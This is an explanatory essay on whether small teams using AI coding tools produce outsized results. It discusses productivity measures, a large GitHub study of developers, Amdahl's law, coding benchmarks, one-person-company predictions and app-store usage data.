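# Small teams with AI coding tools: whether they can produce outsized results, and how to tell if productivity has shifted

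## What is being claimed and how productivity is measured

AI coding tools use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write or change program code. GitHub Copilot, the first to be widely used, came out in 2022 and completed lines of code as programmers typed. The tools of late 2026 can work alone for hours on a written request. Some people in the industry argue that a small team (here, one to about ten people, counting regular contractors) can now build and run products that used to need a whole company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2024 that one person would build a business worth $1 billion. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026) presented Medvi as a candidate. Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online, with two brothers on its staff, and had $401 million of sales in 2025. Others soon expressed doubts, including Forrester in *Beware The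 Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*.

If the sales figure is right, sales were about $200 million per person on the payroll, which is extraordinary. But sales include whatever the firm paid its suppliers, so they overstate what the brothers themselves produced. The figure also doesn't show whether AI made the difference, or how other pairs of founders did with the same tools.

### Three claims in one story

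People who cite such a case may have any of three claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

The most modest claim is that a small team can now do something no team of its size could do before. One sound case is enough to establish it. Anthropic makes a claim of this kind about its own models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), crediting them with helping its engineers finish software migrations (moving a program to a new language or platform) that were otherwise infeasible. Such a claim can be true even if the average team is no faster than before, because a tool might make a few exceptional projects possible while wasting everyone else's time.

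A larger claim is that many teams have become more productive. Economists would look for a productivity shift, which is a lasting rise in output per unit of input across many teams. No single case can show this, because measuring the shift requires counting the teams that tried the tools and failed as well as those that succeeded. It also requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have produced in the same months without AI.

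The broadest claim is that the economy as a whole has become more productive. If an industry accounts for 2% of national output and its productivity rises by half, national productivity rises by only about 1%, which is easy to miss among other changes. Flat national statistics are therefore weak evidence against a shift among software teams, especially because measured growth has lagged behind new technologies before. A jump in national productivity would be equally weak evidence for a shift, since it could have come from other industries.

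### Productivity as a ratio

Productivity is output divided by the inputs used to make it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two main measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of combined inputs, which the bureau lists as labour, capital, energy, materials and purchased services.

A single firm's output can be measured by value added, which is its revenue minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. Revenue alone would count suppliers' work as the firm's own. An invented team of four can serve as an example. The team adopts AI coding tools at the start of its second year, and no prices change.

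| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Bought from other firms | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value added | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hours worked | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Value added per hour | $100 | $125 |

Revenue per hour has doubled, while value added per hour, the better measure of the team's own labour productivity, has risen by 25%. The two differ because the team paid other firms an extra $800,000 for things like advertising, outside contractors and the AI models.

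Total factor productivity rose even less, by about 14%. This calculation leaves out capital for simplicity and weights each input by its share of revenue, averaged over the two years, which gives labour 65% and purchases 35%. Hours stayed the same while purchases grew fivefold, so combined inputs grew by a factor of 5^0.35, or about 1.76. Output doubled, so productivity grew by a factor of 2/1.76, or about 1.14.

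So the same team in the same year has improved by 100%, 25% or 14%, depending on the measure. All three figures are correct, but quoting the first as if it were the last greatly overstates the gain. Value added per hour is usually the figure to ask for when assessing a claim. Total factor productivity is more complete, but it requires data on every input, which private companies seldom publish. Value added per hour does not account for capital, however. Renting computing power reduces value added because it counts as a purchase, whereas buying a server to keep does not, so a team can raise its value added per hour simply by owning more machines.

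### How the national figure comes together

National labour productivity is the same ratio for a whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publication *Productivity Measures* defines it as an index of real output (adjusted for price changes) divided by an index of hours worked. For large sectors, such as all business outside farming, the BLS measures output as value added. The output data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the hours largely from surveys of employers' payrolls, as AI Analytics explains.

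Labor productivity figures come out weeks after the quarter ends because businesses have to report their data and the two agencies have to process it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled its preliminary figures for the third quarter of 2022, which ended on 30 September, for 3 November, about five weeks later. Total factor productivity also requires data on capital, and its figures come out only once a year.

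The early figures also change, because statisticians first estimate output from incomplete returns and replace their guesses as fuller records arrive, sometimes years later. Small revisions can change productivity growth a lot, since it is the difference between two larger growth rates. If output first appears to have grown by 3% over a year and hours by 2%, productivity appears to have grown by about 1%. Revising output growth to 2.5% halves that figure. Quarterly figures exaggerate the effect because the bureau states them at an annual rate, as though the quarter's growth had continued for a year, so a 0.5% rise in a quarter appears as 2%.

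Even when a productivity figure is settled, we cannot infer the cause of a change from the figure alone. Output per hour can rise because of new machinery, better-educated workers, better management or a shift towards more productive industries, and AI would be one influence among these.

### From code to something people use

A software team's output is harder to measure than its hours because code passes through several stages before customers can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and counted what they produced at each stage.

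A developer writes lines of code in files and saves each set of related changes as a commit, a labelled step in the project's history that anyone on the team can later undo. Finished work goes into a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. The whole project is stored in a repository. From time to time its maintainers package it as a release, a numbered version that people can install if they want it.

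The measured gain depends heavily on which stage of software development is counted. Demirer and colleagues compared changes in output between developers who adopted AI tools and similarly active developers from the same calendar week one year earlier. Together, the tools multiplied lines of code by 17.3, commits by 2.8, pull requests by 2.5, the number of projects a developer worked on by 1.5, and releases by 1.3. Two people could therefore describe the same developers with multiples that differ by a factor of thirteen, if one counts lines of code and the other counts releases. The release figure covers only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software themselves.

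This was not a randomised experiment, and developers who take up a new tool may be about to have a busy year anyway. The researchers tested for that in several ways, including by running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. The pattern of shrinking gains is probably more reliable than any single multiple, because the same developers are measured at every stage.

Their explanation is a bottleneck: a slow stage that limits the whole however fast the others become. If AI triples the code but nobody has more time to review it, the code waits. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage that reaches finished output, and the researchers give a formula for how much gets from one stage to the next when human effort there stays fixed:

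growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the earlier stage has grown. θ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the next stage depends on that earlier work. σ, the elasticity of substitution, is how easily extra code can replace human effort such as review. The researchers' estimates are consistent with a σ of 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further.

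The ceiling holds only if human effort at the later stages stays fixed, and Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers will rearrange their time in practice. For example, a developer can use the time saved on writing code to review it.

### Three generations of tools

How much of this chain a tool helps with depends on its generation, so the date of any success story matters. Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types and helps only with writing code.

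Coding agents, which carry out a task over many steps, followed in early 2025. Some, such as Cursor and Claude Code, can navigate a project, edit several files, run the tests and try again when something fails, while the developer watches and approves the changes. Others work alone, such as the one GitHub launched in May 2025, which can be assigned a task, runs in the cloud and produces a draft pull request for a human to review. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now work either way.

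Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. In their model, a tool used near the end of the production process raises finished output more than an equally powerful tool used at the start, because fewer bottlenecks remain to limit its gains. By their classification, none of the three generations of tools handles the final step, deciding what to release.

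### What the tools can do in late 2026

For a small team, whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code matters more than whether it runs, because code that needs rewriting saves little time. FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition, is meant to measure this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of well-known open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a change. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that fails any one of them scores zero. The standard can be strict. In one task, the agent had to route every warning message through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The user would have seen no difference, but the solution failed because a later change to the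 function could have split the messages in two.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October, with larger tasks and more blockers. The top score at its launch was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The 49.1% is a lower limit on the share of Fable 5.2's changes that a maintainer would merge, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style or readability. The tasks are also hard by design, so models should do better on routine changes.

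The price is low compared with a programmer's wages. At a slightly lower setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. Spending more did not reliably improve the work. At the maximum setting, the average rose to $44.70, but the score was lower than at the next setting down.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says that agents still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unwritten constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. One criterion in its test is whether an agent that learns of a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. Because of weaknesses like these, a person has to stay involved even when most of the code is good.

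Agents do better when the goal is clear, even if the work is long and difficult. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks of up to 20 hours each, such as rebuilding the version-control program git in another programming language. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, December 2026) describes another test, in which Berkeley researchers deleted the central piece of code from 48 published computer science projects and asked agents to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28, with five hours per task and no internet access.

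Running a product also involves a lot of work other than programming, for which the tools are less dependable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

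## Why small teams might show the change first

How much a team gains from AI coding tools depends on who uses them and how much of the team's work is coding, so it makes sense to look for large gains in a few unusual teams before looking for them in averages. Someone made a similar argument on an online forum in early 2025, when asking what the tools had changed in the real world. Developers were reporting that AI made them five or ten times as productive, yet the software industry was clearly not producing five or ten times as much. The questioner reasoned that any such gains must belong to a minority of power users, and asked which projects those users had made possible and which had appeared suspiciously fast.

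The questioner would not accept testimonials, economic indicators, counts of lines of code, toy programs, or products that were only a new interface to a language model, and almost nothing met this standard. The questioner half-seriously suggested that untangling what the AI wrote takes up most of the time programmers save, and guessed that the overall gain was 10% to 30%. Several people who replied gave similar figures. They did some tasks many times faster, usually short scripts or work in an unfamiliar language, but these tasks were a small part of the job.

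One participant blamed bottlenecks inside companies. If a task takes an analyst, a programmer and a tester one day each, speeding up the programmer alone gets no more tasks finished. A firm would have to rebuild its process to benefit, and few had begun to. Another participant accepted this but replied that startups run by early adopters have no old process to rebuild, so they should already have been pulling ahead, as should the AI companies themselves. Yet this person had not heard of any startup that had finished a five-year project in one year.

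### How a large gain could stay hidden

The argument depends on people differing widely in how much they get from the tools. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the learning curve is much steeper than most people expect. He was commenting on a trial by the research group METR in which AI slowed experienced developers down, and he pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor before. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson had found a similar divide among businesses, with a small group of power users automating whole streams of work with agents while many businesses made minimal use of AI. Neither observation measures how wide the gap is, and it may narrow as agents take less skill to use.

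Proponents also argue that large firms cannot reorganise quickly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that most firms had adopted AI only shallowly, mainly by paying for subscriptions. A subscription does not change the approvals and handoffs between departments. The usual historical comparison is with electricity. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) described factories laid out around one large engine, with belts carrying its power to the machines. Electric motors made a different layout possible, but the largest gains came only after firms learned to reorganise.

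A new firm can skip that stage. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes researchers who argue that AI lowers the "minimum viable team size" by taking on tasks that once required another hire or a co-founder. The investor Tomasz Tunguz describes the effect on hiring in DevOps Paradox's *Does AI Make Companies More Productive?* (2026). He says most new startups begin with senior engineers and an architect who design the whole system of production, and typically hire no junior engineers until they have about 15 to 20 people.

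Some founders hire nobody. Ben Broca started a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to other founders, and within months it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million of revenue in 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes his case and also reports figures from the payments company Stripe. Thousands of one-person businesses on Stripe take in more than $1 million, and their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the number taking in more than $10 million tripled. Part of the increase may reflect Stripe's growth, and coding agents didn't work well for most of that period.

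These small firms are exceptional, however. In Europe, 52% of large firms use AI, compared with 17% of small ones, so the typical small firm is behind. The argument only requires that a minority of small firms be far ahead, but this makes it harder to test because nobody knows in advance which ones to watch.

A large gain by one person is easier to notice in a small team. A participant in the forum discussion gave the example of a company with 1,000 equally productive workers, ten of whom become ten times as productive. Those ten now produce what 100 people did, and the other 990 produce the same as before, so total output rises from 1,000 to 1,090. A manager could easily attribute that 9% gain to a good year. In a team of ten, one such person would raise output from 10 to 19, which everyone would notice.

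The 9% figure assumes that all the workers were equally productive to begin with. If the ten were engineers who already produced five times as much as their colleagues, total output would rise from 1,040 to 1,490, or 43%, and the gain would be easy to see. The figure also assumes that total output is the sum of what each person produces. If colleagues have to review or sell what the ten produce, the company gains less than 9%.

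National figures dilute such gains much further. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas found gains in studies of particular tasks well before seeing signs of them in US aggregate data in March 2026. Even those signs are hard to interpret. US productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, but Syverson (2026) notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small.

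### Coordination and Amdahl's law

Small teams also lose less time to talking. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty people form 1,225. If each pair has to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person in the team of five spends one hour of a 40-hour week on this, while each person in the team of fifty spends more than 12 hours, or 31% of the week.

Companies avoid most of this overhead by dividing people into teams. If the fifty form ten teams of five, and only the ten team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls to 145. But a question from one team to another then has to pass through two leaders, who may delay or garble it.

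Suppose AI doubles the speed of all the other work but leaves the conversations as they were. A member of the team of five now finishes what used to be a week's work in 20.5 hours, which is 1.95 times as fast. A member of the undivided team of fifty needs about 26 hours, which is only 1.53 times as fast. The small team gains more from the same tool because its members spend a larger share of their week on work that the tool speeds up.

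This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe programs that run on several processors at once. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

total speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

| Share of work that is coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
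| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

An engineer at a large company might spend 30% of the week coding, and a founder building a first product might spend 70%. If a tool makes coding ten times as fast, the engineer's work as a whole goes 1.37 times as fast and the founder's 2.70 times. The shares are only illustrative, but they suggest that a small team's advantage should be greatest before launch, when most of the work may be building. Once there are customers, the founder has to answer them, bill them and find more, so coding takes up a smaller share of the week.

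People who use the tools heavily describe the same limit. Willison (2025), in *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*, estimated a gain of two to five times on typing code, a small part of the job. If that part were 30%, the overall gain would be between 1.18 and 1.32 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited Amdahl's law in May 2026. He says in traeai's annotated transcript, *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, that an organisation producing three or four times as many pull requests soon discovers what else is holding it back, such as security and code review. Amodei has a commercial reason to play such limits down, which makes his admission more credible.

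The bottom right-hand cell of the table matches a much older argument by the software engineer Fred Brooks. He separated the essential difficulty of software, working out exactly what it should do, from the accidental difficulty of getting a computer to do it. Removing all the accidental difficulty can make the work ten times as fast only if that difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the work. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay that applies this reasoning to AI, puts the share far below 90%.

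Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, though, and people change what they do when a task gets faster. One developer in the forum discussion had been spending about a tenth of the working week on mock-ups of screens to show colleagues. AI made that work roughly five times as fast, but the developer kept spending the same time on it, made the mock-ups more detailed and took them through more rounds, and believed the products were considerably better as a result. By the formula, this developer could have gained at most about 9%, but that figure leaves out any improvement in the product. The fraction p can also grow, because the tools mostly wrote code at the time of the forum discussion, whereas agents can now run tests and review changes too.

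### Bets on a one-person company

The best-known version of the argument is Altman's prediction of a one-person company worth $1 billion. *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) reports Altman saying that he and other technology chiefs had a "betting pool" on the year it would happen. Altman said such a company would have been unimaginable without AI.

In May 2025, Amodei predicted a billion-dollar company with one employee in 2026, according to an attendee's account, Creator Economy's *Claude 4 and 10 Takeaways from Anthropic's First AI Summit*. Fast Company's *Thanks to AI, the one-person unicorn is closer than you think* reported the prediction more cautiously, saying it could happen as soon as 2026. According to traeai, Amodei had put the chance at 70% to 80%.

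InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the prediction in May 2026 and said two-person companies built with AI had already passed a billion dollars in valuation. According to traeai, the highest valuation anyone had reached alone was in the hundreds of millions, and Amodei did not name the two-person companies. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many contractors those companies used or what they sold. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* quotes his explanation that a person with an idea used to need several years to gather the resources to carry it out.

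Even a well-documented success would prove less than the headlines suggest. A valuation is what investors will pay for a share of future profits, so a company can be valued at a billion dollars having produced very little. The founder may also have paid contractors for work that neither the founder nor the AI could do. Dan Sutera, a startup founder whom Confino interviewed, would attach a caveat to such a case.

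Small teams also built very valuable companies before AI coding tools existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012, or about $77 million per employee. In 2008 the dating site Plenty of Fish was making $10 million in profit with its founder as the only employee. A one-person company worth $1 billion would far exceed both, but a founder making a few million dollars alone in 2026 would not be new. Staying small can also be hard. Plenty of Fish had about 75 employees when it sold for $575 million in 2015.

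Amodei has since suggested that a more likely outcome than the one in the bet is a team with AI doing what used to take hundreds or thousands of people. That would be a better test of the argument because it depends on the work done rather than on investors' valuation of the company.

### What else limits a small team

Faster building does not make customers respond sooner. Suppose a team takes two weeks to build a feature and then needs four weeks of customer use to learn whether it was a good idea. If AI makes building ten times as fast, the cycle shortens from six weeks to 4.2, and the team learns only 1.43 times as fast. A participant in the forum discussion argued more generally that no reorganisation of a firm can speed up the organisations it deals with.

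Selling is another limit. Tom Coshow, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Fast Company in 2025 that an automatic head of sales was "not even close". AI has improved a good deal since then, but sales still depend on whether a buyer trusts the seller. The investors Confino interviewed expected the first giant one-person company to sell consumer software or run an online shop, because companies that buy software expect regular customer service and stronger security. If they are right, the absence of tiny teams from business software is weak evidence of how fast those teams can write code.

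Some tasks are too risky to hand over to AI. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most founders would not rely on AI to analyse a contract with a major client, because one mistake could be disastrous. Regulators can also constrain small teams: two people can use AI to write advertisements for a medicine in an afternoon, but they still need to know which claims the law allows. Forrester describes a warning letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration objected that Medvi had labelled itself as the maker of drugs it did not make and had claimed, without approval, that they were equivalent to brand-name products. The agency said that failure to correct the violations could lead to seizure or an injunction.

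Large firms, though, already have customers and years of data about them. Tunguz and the hosts of DevOps Paradox settled on the formula that innovation equals invention multiplied by distribution, which is the ability to get a product to the people who would use it. On that view, a startup that invents ten times as fast as a large firm but reaches a hundredth as many people has a tenth of the effect. Tunguz adds that distribution matters more as invention gets cheaper. A small team could therefore be far more productive at making software and still lose to a slower company with a million subscribers.

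Tools that make software easier to build also help competitors. Troy Johnston, who runs a credit-card app alone in Florida and makes about $3,000 a month from it, worries that others can now build the same thing just as easily, 凤凰网科技 reports. When many teams can copy a product, competition lowers its price and most of the benefit goes to customers. A real productivity shift could then produce a lot of good, cheap software but very few rich small teams.

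Size may not be the right thing to look at. By this argument, the advantage goes to organisations that have arranged their work around AI, and some of those are large. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's code output had grown to roughly eight times its 2021–2025 baseline. This somewhat supports the argument, since the forum discussion had named AI companies as a place where gains should appear early. But the figure measures code output, and Demirer and colleagues found the most inflated gains at that stage of production. Amodei acknowledges that as Anthropic ships faster, it has also built up technical debt, meaning hasty work that will need repair later.

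### When missing cases count as evidence

If a thorough search finds no outsized results, that is evidence against them, and its strength depends on how likely such results were to be visible. Suppose you start with even odds that the best small teams have made very large gains. You think there would be an 80% chance of a convincing public case by now if they had, and a 10% chance of a case that looked convincing if they had not. Finding none should then lower your estimate from 50% to about 18%. If the 80% were instead 30%, your estimate should fall only to about 44%.

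Several things could keep that chance low. A team with an unusually good method has reason to hide it from competitors, and a profitable private company need not publish its accounts. Observers also miss things, as when one participant in the forum discussion had not noticed small teams beating established cloud infrastructure suppliers until several people pointed it out. On the other hand, founders who want investment have reason to advertise, and so do companies that sell AI tools. These vendors can see which customers use the tools most and would gain a great deal from a case that stood up to scrutiny. If they kept offering only testimonials, that would be stronger evidence against outsized results than silence from the teams.

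Whether a lack of remarkable cases counts as evidence also depends on the size of the claimed gain. A 30% improvement lets five people do the work of six and a half, which no outsider would notice, so a lack of remarkable cases is no evidence against it. A tenfold improvement would let them do the work of fifty. If thousands of teams had sustained that for a year or two, some should be impossible to overlook, and there should also be a large, visible increase in new software.

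How long to wait depends on when the tools became good enough, which experienced programmers date to late 2025. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" and basically had worked since. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, puts the turning point a month earlier, with the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The forum question therefore came some nine months too early to test what agents can do. The silence it met was fair evidence against the five- and tenfold gains that people were claiming then, but it is weak evidence about later tools.

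A team that started work in December 2025 has now had a year. If it works five times as fast, it should be finishing a project that would once have taken five years. If it works twice as fast, it will finish the same project in mid-2028. Simple apps and online tools should already show whether the larger claims are true, because a small team could have built them in a few months even with the old methods. It is still too early to tell for products that need long trials, regulatory approval or the trust of large customers.

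## Measuring what the team produced

Anyone who says a team did five years' work in one needs a way to measure the work. Lines of code are easy to count but reveal little. The value people get from the software matters most, but it is hard to observe. Commits, pull requests, releases, active users and revenue fall between the two. The closer a measure is to the user, the harder it is for an AI tool to raise it without making anyone better off. But measures close to the user, such as active users and revenue, change slowly and also depend on marketing and luck.

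### Counting code

Lines of code show how much text a team has written or changed, but AI affects this count in ways that are hard to correct for. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real problems from open-source projects. The agents' solutions were consistently longer than the reference solutions, even for models that solved most of the problems. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), by contrast, compared single functions, the small named blocks that make up a program, and found that AI-written ones had roughly half as many lines as human ones. These results can both be true, because an agent can write short functions but too many of them. A line count is still useful for estimating the team's maintenance burden, but not its output.

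Companies also quote the share of their code that AI wrote. This doesn't measure output, since a team could have AI write everything and still finish no more than before. The figures are also hard to interpret because there is no known standard for labelling AI-written lines. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of such claims, traces Google's rising share to two statements its chief executive made eighteen months apart, neither with a published method. The reported share tripled, perhaps because programmers used AI more or because Google counted more kinds of help.

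Commits are a better sign of activity, because each is supposed to be one coherent change. But programmers differ in how often they commit, and so do agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests by GitHub Copilot contain considerably more commits than those by OpenAI's Codex. A team that switched between them could see its commit count change even if it built the same things. Commit counts are most useful for comparing a team with itself over a period when its tools and habits stayed the same.

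A pull request is closer to a finished piece of work, but an agent can open dozens in an afternoon, so the number merged is more informative than the number opened. A merge shows only that somebody accepted the change, and people who work alone often skip pull requests and add their changes directly. The count is most useful when someone other than the author decides what to merge.

A release shows that the maintainers thought a version was ready for other people. A team can inflate the number of releases too, by splitting one large update into five small ones. The count is a reasonable measure of a project's speed if its maintainers have kept the same policy on when to release.

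### What 100,000 developers released

The study by Demirer and colleagues is the best evidence on how far these measures diverge. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never did, but who had opened a pull request on the same date (for some tools, in the same week) a year earlier. They chose the partner whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's. Going back a year avoids comparing adopters with people who were secretly using AI, but anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could affect the result.

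The researchers then compared each developer's weekly output with that developer's earlier average. Output jumped in the first weeks as people experimented, so the main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30. The table shows them for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside a developer. It also shows those agents' effect on the 10% of developers who had been most active on each measure, and the effect of adopting Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run.

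| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Agents alongside, most active tenth | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | −3% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +11% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +12% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +9% | +22% |
| Repositories | +14% | +26% | +7% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | −1% | +12% |

The combined multiples for all the tools fall from 17.3 for lines of code to 3.9 for files and 1.3 for releases. The researchers calculated them by adding the effects of each generation of tools. For commits, autocomplete adds 36%, agents that work alongside the developer add 109% and agents that work alone add 34%, for a total of 179%. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the researchers never followed one group from autocomplete through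 to agents.

Several checks support the figures for commits. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three field experiments on autocomplete with 4,867 developers and found a 26% increase in completed tasks, which is compatible with the 36% here, although their margin of error was wide, from about 6% to 46%. A paid GitHub subscription without AI features had no clear lasting effect on commits, and Docker's effect was much smaller than that of agents. The average number of lines per commit did not fall, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting the same work into more commits.

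The Docker comparison is less reassuring for releases. People who adopted Docker increased their releases by 12%, slightly more than people who adopted autocomplete. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so this doesn't prove that the method is biased. But if the whole Docker effect came from people adopting tools at busy times, the gain from agents working alongside developers would be about 8% rather than 20%.

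The release figure also covers only 2,800 of the 17,346 Claude Code users. The researchers had to drop anyone who had no releases in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. A team building its first product would not be among those who remained. The measure counts how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks put out a release that week, so a developer who made one small fix to a busy project gets credit for a release that other people prepared.

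### Which developers gained most

The averages give every developer's percentage change the same weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although together they produced only 11% more. The weighting matters because less active developers gained most. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter.

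Among the most active tenth of developers, releases did not rise, and the margin of error allows for a gain of only about 3%. This is some evidence against the idea that the best programmers gain most from AI, but the most active developers are not necessarily the most skilled with AI. The researchers also capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end before averaging. The cap stops a few odd accounts from dominating the result, but it also shrinks any exceptional gain, and the largest differences in raw output are likely to come from the most active people. The study is therefore good evidence about typical developers but could easily miss a few extraordinary ones.

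The results also varied by tool. Claude Code users increased their releases by 29%, while the effects were close to zero for Codex and for GitHub's agent that works alongside the developer. The researchers acknowledge that Claude Code's early users may have been better programmers to begin with. They give no results by project size or for people who work alone, which would be the most useful breakdown for judging a small team.

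Two other limits matter for small companies. First, the method finds only people who use agents in public repositories, who make up about 24% of those using autonomous agents, and most commercial products keep their code private. Second, everyone in the study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, so today's tools probably have larger effects than the study measured.

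### From new apps to active users

A release matters little if nobody uses it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps fell for years to 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

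For the App Store, Google Play and Chrome, the researchers added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. They counted installations on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on the App Store, which does not publish downloads. The totals were roughly flat on the App Store and Google Play and continued an earlier decline on Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

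The researchers conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users. People could still benefit by switching to new apps that suit them better. The researchers argue that the rising share of unused apps rules this out, but the number of used apps can grow even as their share falls. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third. Flat totals can also hide a few big successes if other new apps do worse than before.

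The lack of growth in use could mean that the new apps are worse or that people have limited attention, and the researchers cannot tell which. Three months is also a short time for an app to attract users. Still, the data show that launching an app is now weak evidence of having produced something people want.

Active users are better evidence, provided they stay. A team that launches ten products in a month can attract curious visitors to each one, and adding up the sign-ups can make its audience look large. The number to look at is how many people still use a product some months after first trying it. This is especially useful for free products and for new ones that have not started charging.

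### Revenue and value to users

Revenue shows that customers thought the product was worth at least its price, which counting code cannot show. But startups often quote annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $50,000 in its best month can announce an ARR of $600,000 even if half those customers cancel the next month. ARR is especially likely to overstate revenue for AI products because many people subscribe just to see what a new tool can do. Companies that resell access to a language model also pay part of their revenue to the model's supplier, which is another reason to prefer value added.

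Revenue can also understate what a team produced. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a year for an app that gives them $100 a year of benefit. The team earns $200,000, and its users are better off by $800,000 after paying. If rivals then use AI to build similar apps and the price falls to $5, the app still provides $1 million of benefit, but revenue drops to $50,000, making the team look 75% less productive.

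The other measures are proxies for value to users. Someone has to estimate that value, for example from the time a program saves or from what people would pay to keep it. Such estimates are easy to exaggerate, so they are most useful where there is no price to use instead.

### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25 (an earlier section gives the formula). At that value, more code is of little use without more human effort, and vice versa.

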